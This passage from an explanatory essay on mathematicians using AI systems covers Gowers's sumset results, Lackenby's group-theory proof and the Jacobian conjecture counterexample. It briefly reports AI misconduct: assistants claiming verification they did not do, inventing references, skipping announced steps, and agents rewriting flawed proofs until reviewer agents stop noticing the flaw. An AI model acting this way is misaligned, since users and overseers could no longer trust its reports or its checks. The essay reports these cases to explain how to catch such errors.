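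Claude did worse on the even case. It got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own programs correctly, so Stappers ended the search. In a later session of about four hours, Claude spent much of its effort speeding up a search instead of looking for a construction. Stappers suggested a standard solver, which then found individual solutions within seconds.

Other people settled the even case with other models. Ho Boon Suan in Singapore used GPT-5.3-Codex to find a construction for even m ≥ 8, then had GPT-5.4 Pro write a 14-page proof, which he did not need to edit. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (2026) proves the result for every m ≥ 3. A simpler construction for even m took longer to prove. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes computer checks of it up to m = 2,000, made before it had a general proof.

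### Which checks catch which errors

Another guide, *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), recommends much the same precautions, based on experience with agents. The team wrote each of its ten rules after seeing a particular failure. In early experiments, for instance, an agent would announce a full evaluation and then skip steps or move on to something else. The rules require an agent to do what it has announced, use scripts to try to refute its own claims, and mark each claim as verified, partially verified or unverified.

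| Kind of error | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| False lemma | The boundary weights in repeated integration by parts are always symmetric (Bui-Thanh) | Try the smallest case |
| Pattern taken for a law | q = 2b − 3 in Chomp (Padhi) | Compute further cases, and keep the claim labeled as unproved |
| Added assumption | Symmetry assumed in a proof of symmetry (Bui-Thanh) | Read the proof and ask where each assumption comes from |
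| Algebra slip | A missing factor of two (Zimmer and colleagues) | Compare with brute-force results on small cases |
| Faulty code | Rounded division that hid every solution (Padhi) | Run the program on a solved problem |
| Invented reference | Papers that do not exist (Bui-Thanh) | Find the paper and confirm what it proves |
| Unsupported claim of a check | A "thorough verification" of a wrong formula (Bui-Thanh) | Ask for the steps or the script, and rerun it |

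The false lemma in the table came with a believable proof, and Bui-Thanh rejected the lemma after reading the proof closely. Checking the smallest case would also have shown that the lemma is false. The integral of f from 0 to 1 equals f(1) minus the integral of x f′(x) over the same interval. This formula gives f(1) a weight of 1 and f(0) a weight of 0, so the weights are not symmetric.

Testing small cases can also reveal errors in results that are too general to test completely. Zimmer and colleagues ran an agent to derive rules that an optimization program could use to rule out some values of its variables. The agent reversed one inequality, which would have made the program rule out too many values. The agent's scripts ran 2,387 symbolic checks and 487 numerical checks that listed every possible solution of small problems. These checks exposed the mistake before the agent built the rules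 into the program.

The invented references came from a separate project of Bui-Thanh's, in which the model also cited real papers for results they did not support. He now compares the answers of several models and then searches independently. Zimmer and colleagues instead have the agent confirm the exact title, full author list and year from the source before it adds an entry. That prevents invented references, but someone still has to read each paper to see whether it proves the result the model cites it for.

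Added assumptions are the hardest errors to catch by calculation. One assistant derived an impressive error bound by assuming that f″ never changes sign and then, without saying so, treating f″ as constant. The bound is false for most functions, so testing it on one such as x³ could expose the error. Numerical tests could not have exposed the flaw in the circular symmetry proofs, because it is true that half the equations follow from the others. Pixton's example of a model that assumed n/2 was odd is similar if the theorem is true. To find such a gap, someone has to read the argument line by line or write it as a formal proof.

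## Timothy Gowers gives open problems to ChatGPT

Padhi, Bui-Thanh and Stappers all had to supervise their models closely. In late April 2026 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at the Collège de France and Cambridge, gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro several open problems and almost no guidance. By his own account, he contributed no mathematics. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes the exchange and includes a guest section by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student whose work the model built on.

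Gowers looked for problems that might be fairly easy. Combinatorics papers that introduce a new quantity often raise more questions than their authors have time to think about, so some of the questions are probably not very hard. That used to make such papers a good source of first problems for beginners. He chose Nathanson's *Diversity, equity, and inclusion for problems in additive number theory* (2026), the text of a talk arguing that less fashionable problems deserve attention too.

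### Nathanson's problems

The sumset 2A of a set A of whole numbers is the set of all sums of two numbers in A, including each number added to itself. For {0, 1, 2, 3} there are ten pairs but only seven different sums, 0 to 6. Changing the 3 to a 4 gives eight sums, and changing it to a 5 gives nine. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} gives ten, a different sum for each pair.

A set whose pairs all have different sums, like the last one, is called a Sidon set. For a set A of k numbers, 2A is smallest, with 2k − 1 elements, when the numbers are evenly spaced (an arithmetic progression), and largest, with k(k + 1)/2 elements, when A is a Sidon set. Paul Erdős and Endre Szemerédi observed in 1983 that every size in between also occurs. The same is not true for sums of three numbers, since a set of three numbers can have 7, 9 or 10 such sums but not 8.

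Nathanson wanted to know how large the numbers in A need to be to produce every possible size of 2A. For k = 4, the examples above show that numbers from 0 to 6 are enough. He had proved that numbers up to 2ᵏ − 1 are always enough, but this bound is 15 for k = 4 and more than a million for k = 20. He asked whether a bound that grows like a fixed power of k would also work.

### The first answer

ChatGPT worked on this for 17 minutes and 5 seconds and returned a construction in which the largest number grows only like k². It combines a Sidon set with an arithmetic progression and one extra number for fine adjustments, much as in the examples with four numbers.

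Nathanson's own proof builds its sets by induction. Gowers thinks, without having checked too carefully, that it amounts to the same mixture, with powers of 2 serving as the Sidon set. Powers of 2 are larger than necessary, since the first ten run up to 512, whereas a Sidon set of ten numbers can fit between 0 and 55. Mathematicians have long known Sidon sets of k numbers whose largest element grows like k², and the model used one of those.

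No construction can do better by more than a constant factor. If the numbers lie between 0 and N, their sums lie between 0 and 2N, so there are at most 2N + 1 different sums. Reaching the maximum size requires k(k + 1)/2 different sums, so N must be at least about k²/4.

The improvement looks obvious in hindsight, but Gowers suspects that it is obvious only after someone restates Nathanson's induction as a mixture of two kinds of set. He finds it very hard to say whether the model found the improvement by restating the induction this way.

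Gowers asked for the argument in the style of a preprint, which took another 2 minutes and 23 seconds, and spent some time convincing himself it was correct. He then posed the same question for sums of two *different* numbers. The model answered it without trouble and, at his request, wrote up both results in a single note.

### From two summands to any number

Gowers then asked about hA, the set of sums of h numbers from A. He was much less optimistic about this. Mathematicians know exactly which sizes hA can have when h = 2, but nobody has a complete list for general h. It seemed to him that one would have to start with an unknown set of large numbers and somehow build a set of smaller numbers with the same number of sums. He writes that he still doesn't know how to do that.

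Rajagopal (2025), in *Possible Sizes of Sumsets*, had already removed this obstacle by finding the exact list of sizes for each h once k is large enough. He later explained to Gowers that the real difficulty was constructing the sets, because the construction needs more adjustable parts as h grows. His own sets had the right numbers of sums, but their elements grew exponentially with k. The task for ChatGPT was therefore to tighten an existing argument, and it took five requests:

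| Request | Working time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the bound for general h | 16 min 41 s | A bound exponential in a power of k just above k^(1/2), instead of in k |
| Write it up as a preprint | 47 min 39 s | First preprint |
| Try for a polynomial bound | 13 min 33 s | An optimistic outline, with a couple of technical statements still to check |
| Check those statements | 9 min 12 s | The check was done |
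| Write it up as a preprint | 31 min 40 s | Second preprint, with a polynomial bound |

The times add up to just under two hours, two-thirds of which went to the write-ups. The first result was already a big improvement. With k = 10,000, ignoring constants, it lowers an exponent from 10,000 to little more than 100.

To check the first preprint, Gowers would have had to read Rajagopal's paper carefully, so he sent the preprint to Nathanson instead. Nathanson forwarded it to Rajagopal, who thought it looked correct. Rajagopal and the model both suggested possible ways to reach a polynomial bound. Rajagopal also had a precise question, which Gowers passed to the model. Rajagopal's construction used geometric series, in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, and he asked whether other sets could have similar numbers of sums without such large elements. He had no idea whether this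 was possible.

### How the model replaced the geometric series

One of Rajagopal's series is 0, 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024. A set of seven numbers can have at most 210 different sums of four members, and this one has 205. The five missing sums come from coincidences such as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 and 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. Each additional term creates one more coincidence, so choosing the length of the series gives fine control over the number of sums, but each additional term is four times as large as the last.

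The terms grow so fast because the coincidences form a chain, in which 4 is four times 1, 16 is four times 4, and 64 is four times 16. ChatGPT's construction replaces the chain with separate pairs. It starts with a set U of numbers whose short sums are all different, apart from reorderings of the same sum, and adds zero and 4u for each u in U. Each u produces one coincidence, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0, and no pair has to be larger because of another. If U has three elements, the new set has seven, as the series does, and 207 different sums of four elements.

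For large sets, this gives only about half as many coincidences as a series of the same length. The proof still works because it needs so few coincidences, compared with k, that the sets can be twice as long.

The numbers in U must have no coincidences even among sums of h² terms, because a sum of h elements of the new set can expand into as many as h² elements of U. This happens because 4u stands for four copies of u, and the proof also uses other multipliers up to h. Rajagopal calls the use of this condition to control much shorter sums "quite ingenious".

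Finite-field constructions, which go back to Singer in 1938 and Bose and Chowla in 1963, give r such numbers no larger than about r to the power h². For fixed h, this bound is polynomial in r, though of high degree. Doubling r therefore multiplies the range by a fixed factor, whereas doubling the length of a geometric series roughly squares its largest term. The model's preprint built U in a different, less efficient way, and Rajagopal substituted the finite-field construction when he worked out an explicit bound.

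Leaving out the zero gives a coarser adjustment. Each coincidence then involves two elements of U, as in u + u + u + u + 4v = 4u + v + v + v + v, so the number of coincidences grows with the number of pairs.

The full proof combines sets of both types, for multipliers from 2 to h, with an arithmetic progression and an extra number. The parameters change the number of sums in steps of different sizes. The smallest step is one, and each larger step is no larger than the whole range covered by the parameter with the next smaller step. Varying all the parameters therefore produces every number of sums in the range. This part of the argument is almost identical to Rajagopal's, with the new sets in place of his series.

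Rajagopal calculated that numbers up to k^(10h³) are enough when k is sufficiently large. The bound must be at least about kʰ, so for h = 3 the true exponent is between 3 and 270. In July, Nathanson (2026) still listed finding the smallest possible bound as an open problem in *A problem on sumset sizes of sets of lattice points*. Shin (2026), in *Iterated-sumset spectra*, has since settled how the bound grows when k is fixed and h increases, which is like h^(k − 2).

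### Who contributed what

Rajagopal said the polynomial proof was almost certainly correct, and Gowers understood him to mean the ideas as well as the individual lines. Rajagopal was particularly well placed to judge, because most of the proof followed his own and he had worked through the new construction in detail to derive the explicit bound. Still, one expert's judgment is weaker evidence than a formal proof.

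Gowers says that his mathematical input was zero and that he did nothing clever with the prompts, but he chose the problems, asked for more when an answer looked promising, and found someone who could check the results. Nathanson had formulated the questions, and Rajagopal had supplied the framework and the question that pointed to the part that needed replacing. The full headline of The Decoder's *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research* therefore goes too far when it adds "with zero human help". A remark in Rajagopal's published paper credits the model with the polynomial bound, after "light prompting" from him and Gowers.

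The model seems to have supplied the decisive step. Rajagopal calls its first improvement a routine modification of his work, but says he would have been very proud to find the pairs construction after a week or two of thought. As far as he can tell, the idea is "completely original". He knows better than anyone what it adds to his own paper, but it is harder to know whether it has a precedent elsewhere. Gowers observes in the same post that clever arguments from language models often turn out to have one. The editorial introduction to *Possible Sizes of Sumsets*, published with the paper in July, says that ChatGPT made heavy use of Rajagopal's ideas and added some new ones.

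The exchange contains no serious disagreement, so it doesn't show how the model would have handled one. The model's first outline of the polynomial argument usefully included a list of the statements that still needed checking, whereas Bui-Thanh's assistant said it had thoroughly verified a formula that was wrong.

Gowers judged the result at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He didn't consider it amazing, because it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. But a doctoral student would have needed a good deal of time to digest Rajagopal's paper, learn its algebraic techniques and look for places to improve it.

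This worries him as a supervisor, because a relatively gentle open problem is an obvious way to start a student on research, and a model may now solve it first. He adds that students can use models too, so their task becomes working with a model to prove something it could not prove alone. Gowers calls this sort of work collaboration. He had done quite a lot of it by May and found the models' contributions useful but not game-changing.

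Gowers is also unsure how far the result generalizes. Combinatorialists often start from a definite question and work backwards. In other fields, mathematicians may start from a set of related ideas and see where they lead, which requires a sense of what observations are interesting.

His later experience suggests that the May exchange went unusually well. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August, Gowers (2026) said that a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, often proposed approaches to open problems that sounded promising until he thought about them. It also often reported that it had reduced a problem to a narrower question, which was encouraging until it had happened five times without obvious progress. In May the earlier model had also left a couple of narrower questions open, but those were resolved within ten minutes. Gowers thinks that models still lack a good "nose"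 for whether they are getting anywhere. The earlier model had less need for one when working on the polynomial bound, because Rajagopal's paper already provided a route to the answer.

### A thought experiment about achievement

Gowers ends the May post by asking what people can still hope to gain from doing mathematics. He suspects that the time when someone could enjoy having their name forever attached to a theorem may be nearly over. To explain why, he imagines a mathematician who solves a major problem in a long exchange with a language model. The mathematician gives the model useful guidance, but the model does all the technical work and has the main ideas. Gowers does not think we would regard this as a major achievement of the mathematician.

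Gowers doesn't say whether the achievement would instead belong to the model, the company that trained it, the people whose earlier work it used, or nobody. When a doctoral student proves a theorem under close guidance, mathematicians credit the student with the proof, however much the adviser helped. In Gowers's example the model does the student's part, but it is much less clear that a model can achieve something in the sense that earns a person admiration. He says only that nobody needs credit for the result of his own experiment, except that Rajagopal deserves plenty for the framework.

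The verdict also depends on crediting the model with *all* the main ideas. Voss's proof would be a harder case, because he supplied the function that made the model's inequality usable. Gowers thinks that guiding a model well takes skill, but he doesn't equate it with solving the problem. He expects people who have solved hard problems themselves to be much better at solving problems with AI, in the way that good programmers get more out of AI coding tools.

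One programmer who replied to this passage online doubted that the comparison with coding holds. Customers pay for usable software, so programmers who deliver it faster with AI still get hired, but the programmer wasn't sure that mathematics has anything similar. Another reader, a physics professor, questioned how much independence the experiment showed. Gemini had found a missing imaginary unit that the professor had spent days looking for, but it also kept making conceptual errors that only someone who knew the subject would spot. The professor thought of such models as very efficient students who still need a lot of mentoring.

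Others do mathematics for reasons the thought experiment doesn't cover. Daniel M. Gessell, a retired reader who commented on the blog post *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026), expects models to help find more and more proofs, but he solves problems as a hobby and prefers to do so without them. Gowers agrees that solving a problem can be very satisfying even when the answer is already known, but he doesn't think this is reason enough to spend several years on a doctorate. He thinks the better reason is that struggling with hard problems teaches people how problem-solving works, which they can't learn just by reading other people's solutions.

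## Marc Lackenby repairs a flawed machine proof

Unlike Gowers, Marc Lackenby of the University of Oxford worked from a rejected proof. In 2026 he gave an open question in group theory to the AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system made up of many agents. One agent wrote a proof, another found a flaw in it, and Lackenby saw how to repair it.

### A team of agents with its own reviewers

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench in which the user talks mainly to one agent, the project coordinator. It asks what exactly the user wants to know and proposes a list of goals. Once the user approves them, it starts several parallel workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can give tasks to agents that search the literature, write programs or attempt proofs. All the agents run on standard Gemini models.

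The user can message the project coordinator at any time, and the coordinator prompts the user for help when the work stalls. In the paper's sample session, a user wants an upper bound on the area of a "sofa" that can get around both left-hand and right-hand corners. The computer search is too slow, so the coordinator prompts the user for a better way to reduce the number of cases.

Each workstream produces a draft paper of its results. Margin notes show where particular claims came from, and highlighting marks passages where the review has stalled. The user can ask about the draft in the chat, or download it, edit it and upload the new version.

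Reviewer agents check the draft's logic, references and code, and the workstream cannot finish until all of them approve. If it can't satisfy them, the user sees the draft with a prominent warning. The system keeps such failures because knowing what doesn't work is often useful. Lackenby saw the draft he repaired only because the system had kept it.

### Problem 21.10 of the Kourovka Notebook

Group theorists have collected open problems in the Kourovka Notebook since 1965, when they met in Kourovka, a village near Sverdlovsk. The current edition is *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014), which the editors keep updating. Its 21st issue, from 2026, added 150 problems, including one by Y. Barnea about ways of specifying a finite group.

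A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the eight symmetries of a square. Write σ for a quarter turn and τ for a flip. Every symmetry of the square is a combination of these two, so σ and τ are *generators* of the group. A *relation* is an equation between combinations of generators. For the square, three relations are enough:

σ⁴ = 1, τ² = 1 and τ⁻¹στ = σ⁻¹.

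The first equation means that four quarter turns change nothing, and the second means that two flips change nothing. The third means that a turn between two flips has the same effect as a turn in the opposite direction. Every other equation between symmetries of the square follows from these three. A list of generators and relations that specifies a group in this way is called a *presentation*.

Removing a relation usually makes the group larger. In this presentation, removing any one of the three makes it infinite. Without σ⁴ = 1, for example, repeated turns need never return to the start. Barnea calls a presentation *just finite* if its group is finite but removing any relation makes the group infinite.

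A small change can remove this property. In *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (2026), Lackenby points out that the third relation for the square can also be written as τ⁻¹στ = σ³, since three quarter turns forward are the same as one back. The three relations still specify the symmetries of the square. But without σ⁴ = 1, the other two still limit the order of σ. Putting a flip on each side of σ turns it into σ³, and doing so again gives σ⁹. Two flips change nothing, so σ⁹ = σ and σ⁸ = 1. The group is therefore still finite, with 16 elements.

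Barnea asked whether every finite group has at least one just finite presentation. The answer is yes for a group that has a presentation with equally many generators and relations, because removing any relation leaves fewer relations than generators, which always gives an infinite group. Many finite groups have no such presentation, so they need another argument.

### From a rejected draft to a theorem

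Lackenby typed in the problem as Barnea had stated it. The system confirmed the problem's meaning and started two workstreams, one to prove the statement and one to refute it. The first result was a proof that the system itself had marked as incorrect.

According to Zheng and colleagues, that draft apparently came from the workstream trying to refute the statement. One agent ran a computer search for presentations that are not "just finite" and found two, and the workstream's coordinator developed these into a general method for producing more. The coordinator noted that this didn't answer Barnea's question, because a group with one unsuitable presentation may also have a suitable one, as the square's symmetry group does. It stopped there and submitted a report with a sharper conjecture.

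During the review, a reviewer agent found a way to prove Barnea's statement, and the coordinator rewrote the report around that method. A reviewer then found a case that the new argument did not cover, and the agents could not resolve it.

When Lackenby read the draft, he saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". From the reviewer's criticism, he learned exactly where the argument broke down, and he realized he knew how to fill the gap. He explained the repair, and the system confirmed it and wrote a complete proof. Lackenby then generalized the theorem, added examples and uploaded his version for a final review. The system found two minor issues, which he fixed.

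### The gap and the repair

The proof starts from any presentation without superfluous relations, meaning that removing a relation always changes the group, even if only to a larger finite one. It writes each relation in the form r = 1, where r is some combination of the generators. For each relation, it then adds a new generator b and replaces r = 1 with a pair of relations:

r⁻¹br = b² and b⁻¹rb = r².

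This pair forces both r and b to be the identity, by a 1954 lemma of B. H. Neumann. To see why, take the product r⁻¹b⁻¹rb. By the second relation, the last three factors multiply to r², so the whole product is r. By the first relation, the first three factors multiply to b⁻², so the whole product is also b⁻¹. Therefore r = b⁻¹, so r and b commute, and the first relation reduces to b = b². Hence b is the identity, and so is r.

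The new presentation therefore specifies the same group as the old one. For the square, the version with σ³ becomes a presentation with five generators and six relations. The advantage is that both relations in a pair are necessary. If r⁻¹br = b² is missing, one can set every generator except b equal to the identity. Then r is also the identity, and the remaining relations hold whatever b is. So b can have infinite order, which makes the group infinite.

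This shortcut doesn't work without the other relation, b⁻¹rb = r², because r⁻¹br = b² then becomes b = b². The proof instead treats the group as two smaller groups glued together along the powers of r. The first, H, is the group given by the original presentation without r = 1. The second contains r and b, with the relation r⁻¹br = b².

A combination of this kind is infinite if each group has an element outside the shared part, because multiplying two such elements alternately, one from each group, gives longer and longer products that never repeat. The second group always has such an element, b. This uses the fact that r is not the identity in H, which is true because the relation r = 1 was not superfluous. H has one too unless every element of H is a power of r, and the draft had no argument for that case.

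A small example shows that the exception can occur. The relations x² = 1 and x³ = 1 together define the group with only one element, and both are needed. Let r be x³, so that the second relation is r = 1. Without it, x² = 1 leaves a group H with two elements, in which x³ equals x, so every element of H is a power of r. After the replacement, removing b⁻¹rb = r² gives a group with just six elements, equivalent to the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. The construction fails here, so the reviewer agent was right to reject the draft.

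Lackenby's repair was to show that the exception never arises for the groups that need the construction. Setting r = 1 in H gives back the original group. If every element of H is a power of r, then H is *cyclic*, which means that a single element generates it, and the original group must be cyclic too. But a finite cyclic group already has a just finite presentation with one generator and one relation, xⁿ = 1. One can therefore deal with cyclic groups at the start and use the construction only for the others. (The exception is in fact even rarer than this, because setting r = 1 when everything is a power of r leaves only the identity.)

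Lackenby's generalization concerns Property (FA), which all finite groups and some infinite groups have. A group has this property if, whenever it acts on a tree (a connected network without loops), some point of the tree stays fixed. He proved that every finitely presented group with Property (FA) has a finite presentation in which removing any relation destroys the property. Barnea's question is a special case because a group without Property (FA) cannot be finite. The proof needed only minor changes because a glued group of the kind above can always act on a tree without fixing any point.

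### Who corrected whom

Google DeepMind wrote the longer account of this exchange to present its own product, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft parts of the text. Lackenby gives a shorter account in his paper, which agrees on the main points. He writes that the system proposed essentially the published proof, found the flaw but could not resolve it, and then confirmed and wrote up his fix. His account isn't independent, since Zheng and colleagues thank him for advice on the workflow and the interface. Both accounts are summaries written afterwards, so they include little about false starts.

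Even so, this is one of the best documented cases of a mathematician and an AI system correcting each other. The reviewer agent correctly identified a missing case. Lackenby saw that the case was harmless, which the agents had missed despite pinpointing the difficulty. The system then found two issues in the text that Lackenby had revised himself. By comparison, Bui-Thanh had to find most of the assistants' mistakes in his project himself or ask for the check that exposed them.

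The system supplied the strategy, and Lackenby's repair takes up only a few sentences, but the proof needed it. A less experienced user might have taken the warning at face value and abandoned the draft. Padhi's comparisons with known values would not have helped much, because the missing step was an argument about all finite groups. Lackenby thinks "the system works best when the user is familiar with the area", and he sees little point in having it solve a problem he knows nothing about. In *Enter the centaur* (Thomas, 2026), Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney similarly considers coding agents most useful to people who already have some idea of what they are doing.

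The problem's difficulty is hard to judge because it was new in the 2026 issue and has no long history of failed attempts. The Notebook's editors list the solution simply as Lackenby's. For many other problems, they write that a named mathematician has confirmed an AI solution. They do this for several of the eight solutions that *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (van Doorn, Judin and colleagues, 2026) credits to the AI system Aristotle working without mathematical guidance. If an AI solution has no such confirmation, the editors mark the problem with a special sign and ask readers to regard it as unsolved.

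### Other users of the system

Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University brought conjectures that the coefficients in a certain expansion are positive and form a log-concave sequence, meaning the square of each is at least the product of its two neighbors. Bérczi wrote an introduction to the problem for the system, including a hint from earlier work with AlphaEvolve. In one workstream, a computation showed that the conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2 but seemed to hold for larger n, and that the original proof plan would not work. Another agent then proposed a new plan for the corrected statement.

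The system produced proofs of two of the conjectures. People were still checking these proofs when the paper appeared in May 2026. A note in the margin drew Bérczi's attention to a key insight, and he asked about it in the chat. He warned that using the system well takes skill.

Semon Rezchikov asked the system a technical question from his research on Hamiltonian systems, which are mathematical models of motion. Its answer included a key lemma that essentially settled the question, with an elegant proof that held up under careful checking. Other AI systems had failed with the same prompt, but Zheng and colleagues caution that nobody ran repeated attempts under controlled conditions. Rezchikov also valued the system for helping him find out sooner that an approach he might have spent a week thinking about was a dead end.

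The three projects are selected successes. The paper describes the work of three users, while its acknowledgments thank more than 35 people for testing the system. It reports that some other users found the system less effective, but doesn't say how many or describe a failed project. No Google DeepMind researcher supervised the three projects, but Rezchikov had given detailed feedback on the system. Aarhus University also reports that Bérczi coauthored another Google DeepMind paper, on a system that writes proofs in Lean.

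Lackenby operated the tool himself, but company staff were more involved in a later Google project. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026) describes how Google researchers led the work with the AI, while a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong supplied insights and feedback to guide its reasoning. According to the paper, AI generated the overwhelming majority of the new ideas, but the human contributions were also critical. Google plans to give outside mathematicians access to more of the system's collaborative features.

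### How well one model can review another

Many systems for mathematics now include a reviewer. Aletheia, for instance, has a separate reviewing agent, according to InfoQ (2026). Etingof's advice to pass a proof back and forth between two chatbots is a manual version of the same idea.

There is some evidence that a separate AI reviewer helps. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a problem about algebraic groups for which GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof. Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes and another verifies, found a correct proof in 44 minutes using GPT-5.5. That is only one problem, but the AI co-mathematician offers further evidence. In May 2026 it solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of short research problems with checkable answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, scored 19% alone. Besides reviewers,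 though, the full system had better tools, could pursue several approaches at once and probably used much more computation.

Review can also make a bad proof harder to recognize. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent that cannot repair a flaw sometimes keeps rewriting the argument until the reviewer no longer detects the flaw. They say this is relatively rare, but the remaining flaw can be hard for people to spot too. Neat typesetting adds to the problem, because mathematicians tend to associate it with careful work. In Lackenby's case the agents left the gap visible, so he could repair it.

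Sometimes the writer and the reviewer never agree, and the reasoning may then get worse with each revision, which some people call a "death spiral". Early users learned to recognize this and to trust the results less. An overly critical reviewer can also report errors that don't exist. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes OSVerify, a system that addresses this by having one agent propose errors and another check whether they are real.

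The AI co-mathematician's proofs are all in ordinary prose, so even unanimous approval from its reviewers is weaker evidence than a formal proof. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a system that works in Lean. *MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench that already uses Lean. The mathematician chooses one of several proposed strategies, and the system divides it into a chart of steps. Agents then prove the steps, and Lean checks each one. When Zhang and colleagues gave language models deliberately incorrect proofs, the models' ability to find the errors varied sharply.

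Lean would not have accepted Lackenby's draft either, because the exceptional case would have remained as an unproved step. The reviewer agents rejected bad arguments too, but one of them also suggested the strategy for the proof, which a proof checker cannot do. It made the suggestion while reviewing a report that had been heading in the opposite direction.

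## The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and credited the Anthropic model Claude Fable 5 with helping to find it. Anyone who knows some calculus can check the counterexample in an hour or so, whereas Lackenby's theorem needed an expert who could see that a reviewer's objection was harmless. But outsiders know far less about how the counterexample was found, because Alpöge has not published his conversation with the model.

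### Polynomial maps and their inverses

A *polynomial map* takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. For example, the two-variable map

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). It is easy to reverse. If the output is (u, v), the input was (u − v², v), so the inverse is a polynomial map too.

The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map magnifies area (or volume, in three dimensions) near each point. For a map (f, g) in two variables, it equals

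∂f/∂x × ∂g/∂y − ∂f/∂y × ∂g/∂x.

In the example, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. The map slides each horizontal line sideways, which distorts shapes without changing their areas. By contrast, the map (x, y) → (x², y) has determinant 2x, which is zero when x = 0. It folds the plane along the line x = 0, so (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both go to (9, 0).

If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its Jacobian determinant must be a nonzero constant. Applying the map and then its inverse changes nothing, so their determinants multiply to 1, which is possible for polynomials only if both are constants. The Jacobian conjecture states the converse, that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. The variables can be complex numbers.

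Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, describes the Jacobian conjecture as the assertion that a map one can undo locally can also be undone globally. A nonzero Jacobian determinant keeps nearby points apart, but two distant points can still land in the same place if the map is not polynomial. For example, the map (x, y) → (eˣ, ye⁻ˣ) has determinant 1 everywhere but sends both (0, 0) and (2πi, 0) to (1, 0). The conjecture is that polynomial maps cannot do this. It holds in one variable, because a polynomial with a nonzero constant derivative is a straight line.

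### Reasons for belief and doubt

Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable case in 1884, with a flawed proof, and Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the general conjecture in 1939. Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. In the Monash Lens article *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Melissa Lee of Monash University names Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner among the mathematicians who published or announced proofs with subtle errors.

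They had some reason to expect a proof. The conjecture is true for every map of degree at most 2, in any number of variables, and computer-assisted work had confirmed it in two variables up to degree 100. A counterexample would also be easy to recognize, and nobody had found one.

But much of this evidence concerned only two variables. Between 1997 and 2011, the specialists Arno van den Essen, Tzuong-Tsieng Moh and Edward Formanek each suggested that the conjecture might hold in two variables and fail in higher dimensions. The theorem about degree 2 is also less reassuring than it looks. Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright had shown that adding variables can turn a counterexample of any degree into one of degree 3, so if the conjecture was false, it was already false at degree 3.

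### What Alpöge disclosed

Alpöge's post on X contained the map, its determinant and three points that the map sends to the same place. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem, and "my other close friend fable" for working during the World Cup final. Sources date the post to either July 19 or July 20 because it went up on July 19 in the United States, when it was already July 20 in much of the world. New Scientist, as excerpted by Human Progress, reported that the counterexample was 216 characters long.

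Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London called the Jacobian conjecture probably the biggest in which AI had played a significant role. Mathew was more reserved, telling Eva Roytburg of Fortune that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Alpöge did not respond to a request for comment (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

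The post therefore establishes who asked the question and which model Alpöge used, but little else about the exchange. He did not say how many attempts it took, whether he or Mathew suggested what kind of map to look for, or whether Fable ran search programs. The November 2026 paper *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* still cites the July announcement as its source for the counterexample. Anthropic disclosed more about an August result on the Riemann zeta function, describing the prompts and releasing detailed transcripts.

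### Checking the three points

The map takes (x, y, z) to three outputs:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y is zero, so f₁ = z = −1/4 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The outputs are

f₁ = −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

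f₂ = −3/2 + 3 × 1/4 × 13/2 − 3 × 9/4 × 1/2 = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. The third point in the post, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), goes there too, because it differs from one of them only in the signs of x and y. Changing those signs leaves f₁ the same and changes the signs of f₂ and f₃, which are zero here.

One can also see without these points that the map has no inverse. The third output, f₃, factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), so it is zero on the plane x = 0 and on the surface 3xy + x²z = 2. The plane and the surface never meet, because 3xy + x²z is zero whenever x is. A polynomial inverse would map the plane of outputs with f₃ = 0 to one connected surface, not two separate ones.

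### Checking the determinant

In three variables the determinant combines nine derivatives, so most people used a computer for the algebra. A teacher's blog post, *Jacobian conjecture solution*, includes short Mathematica code that computes the determinant.

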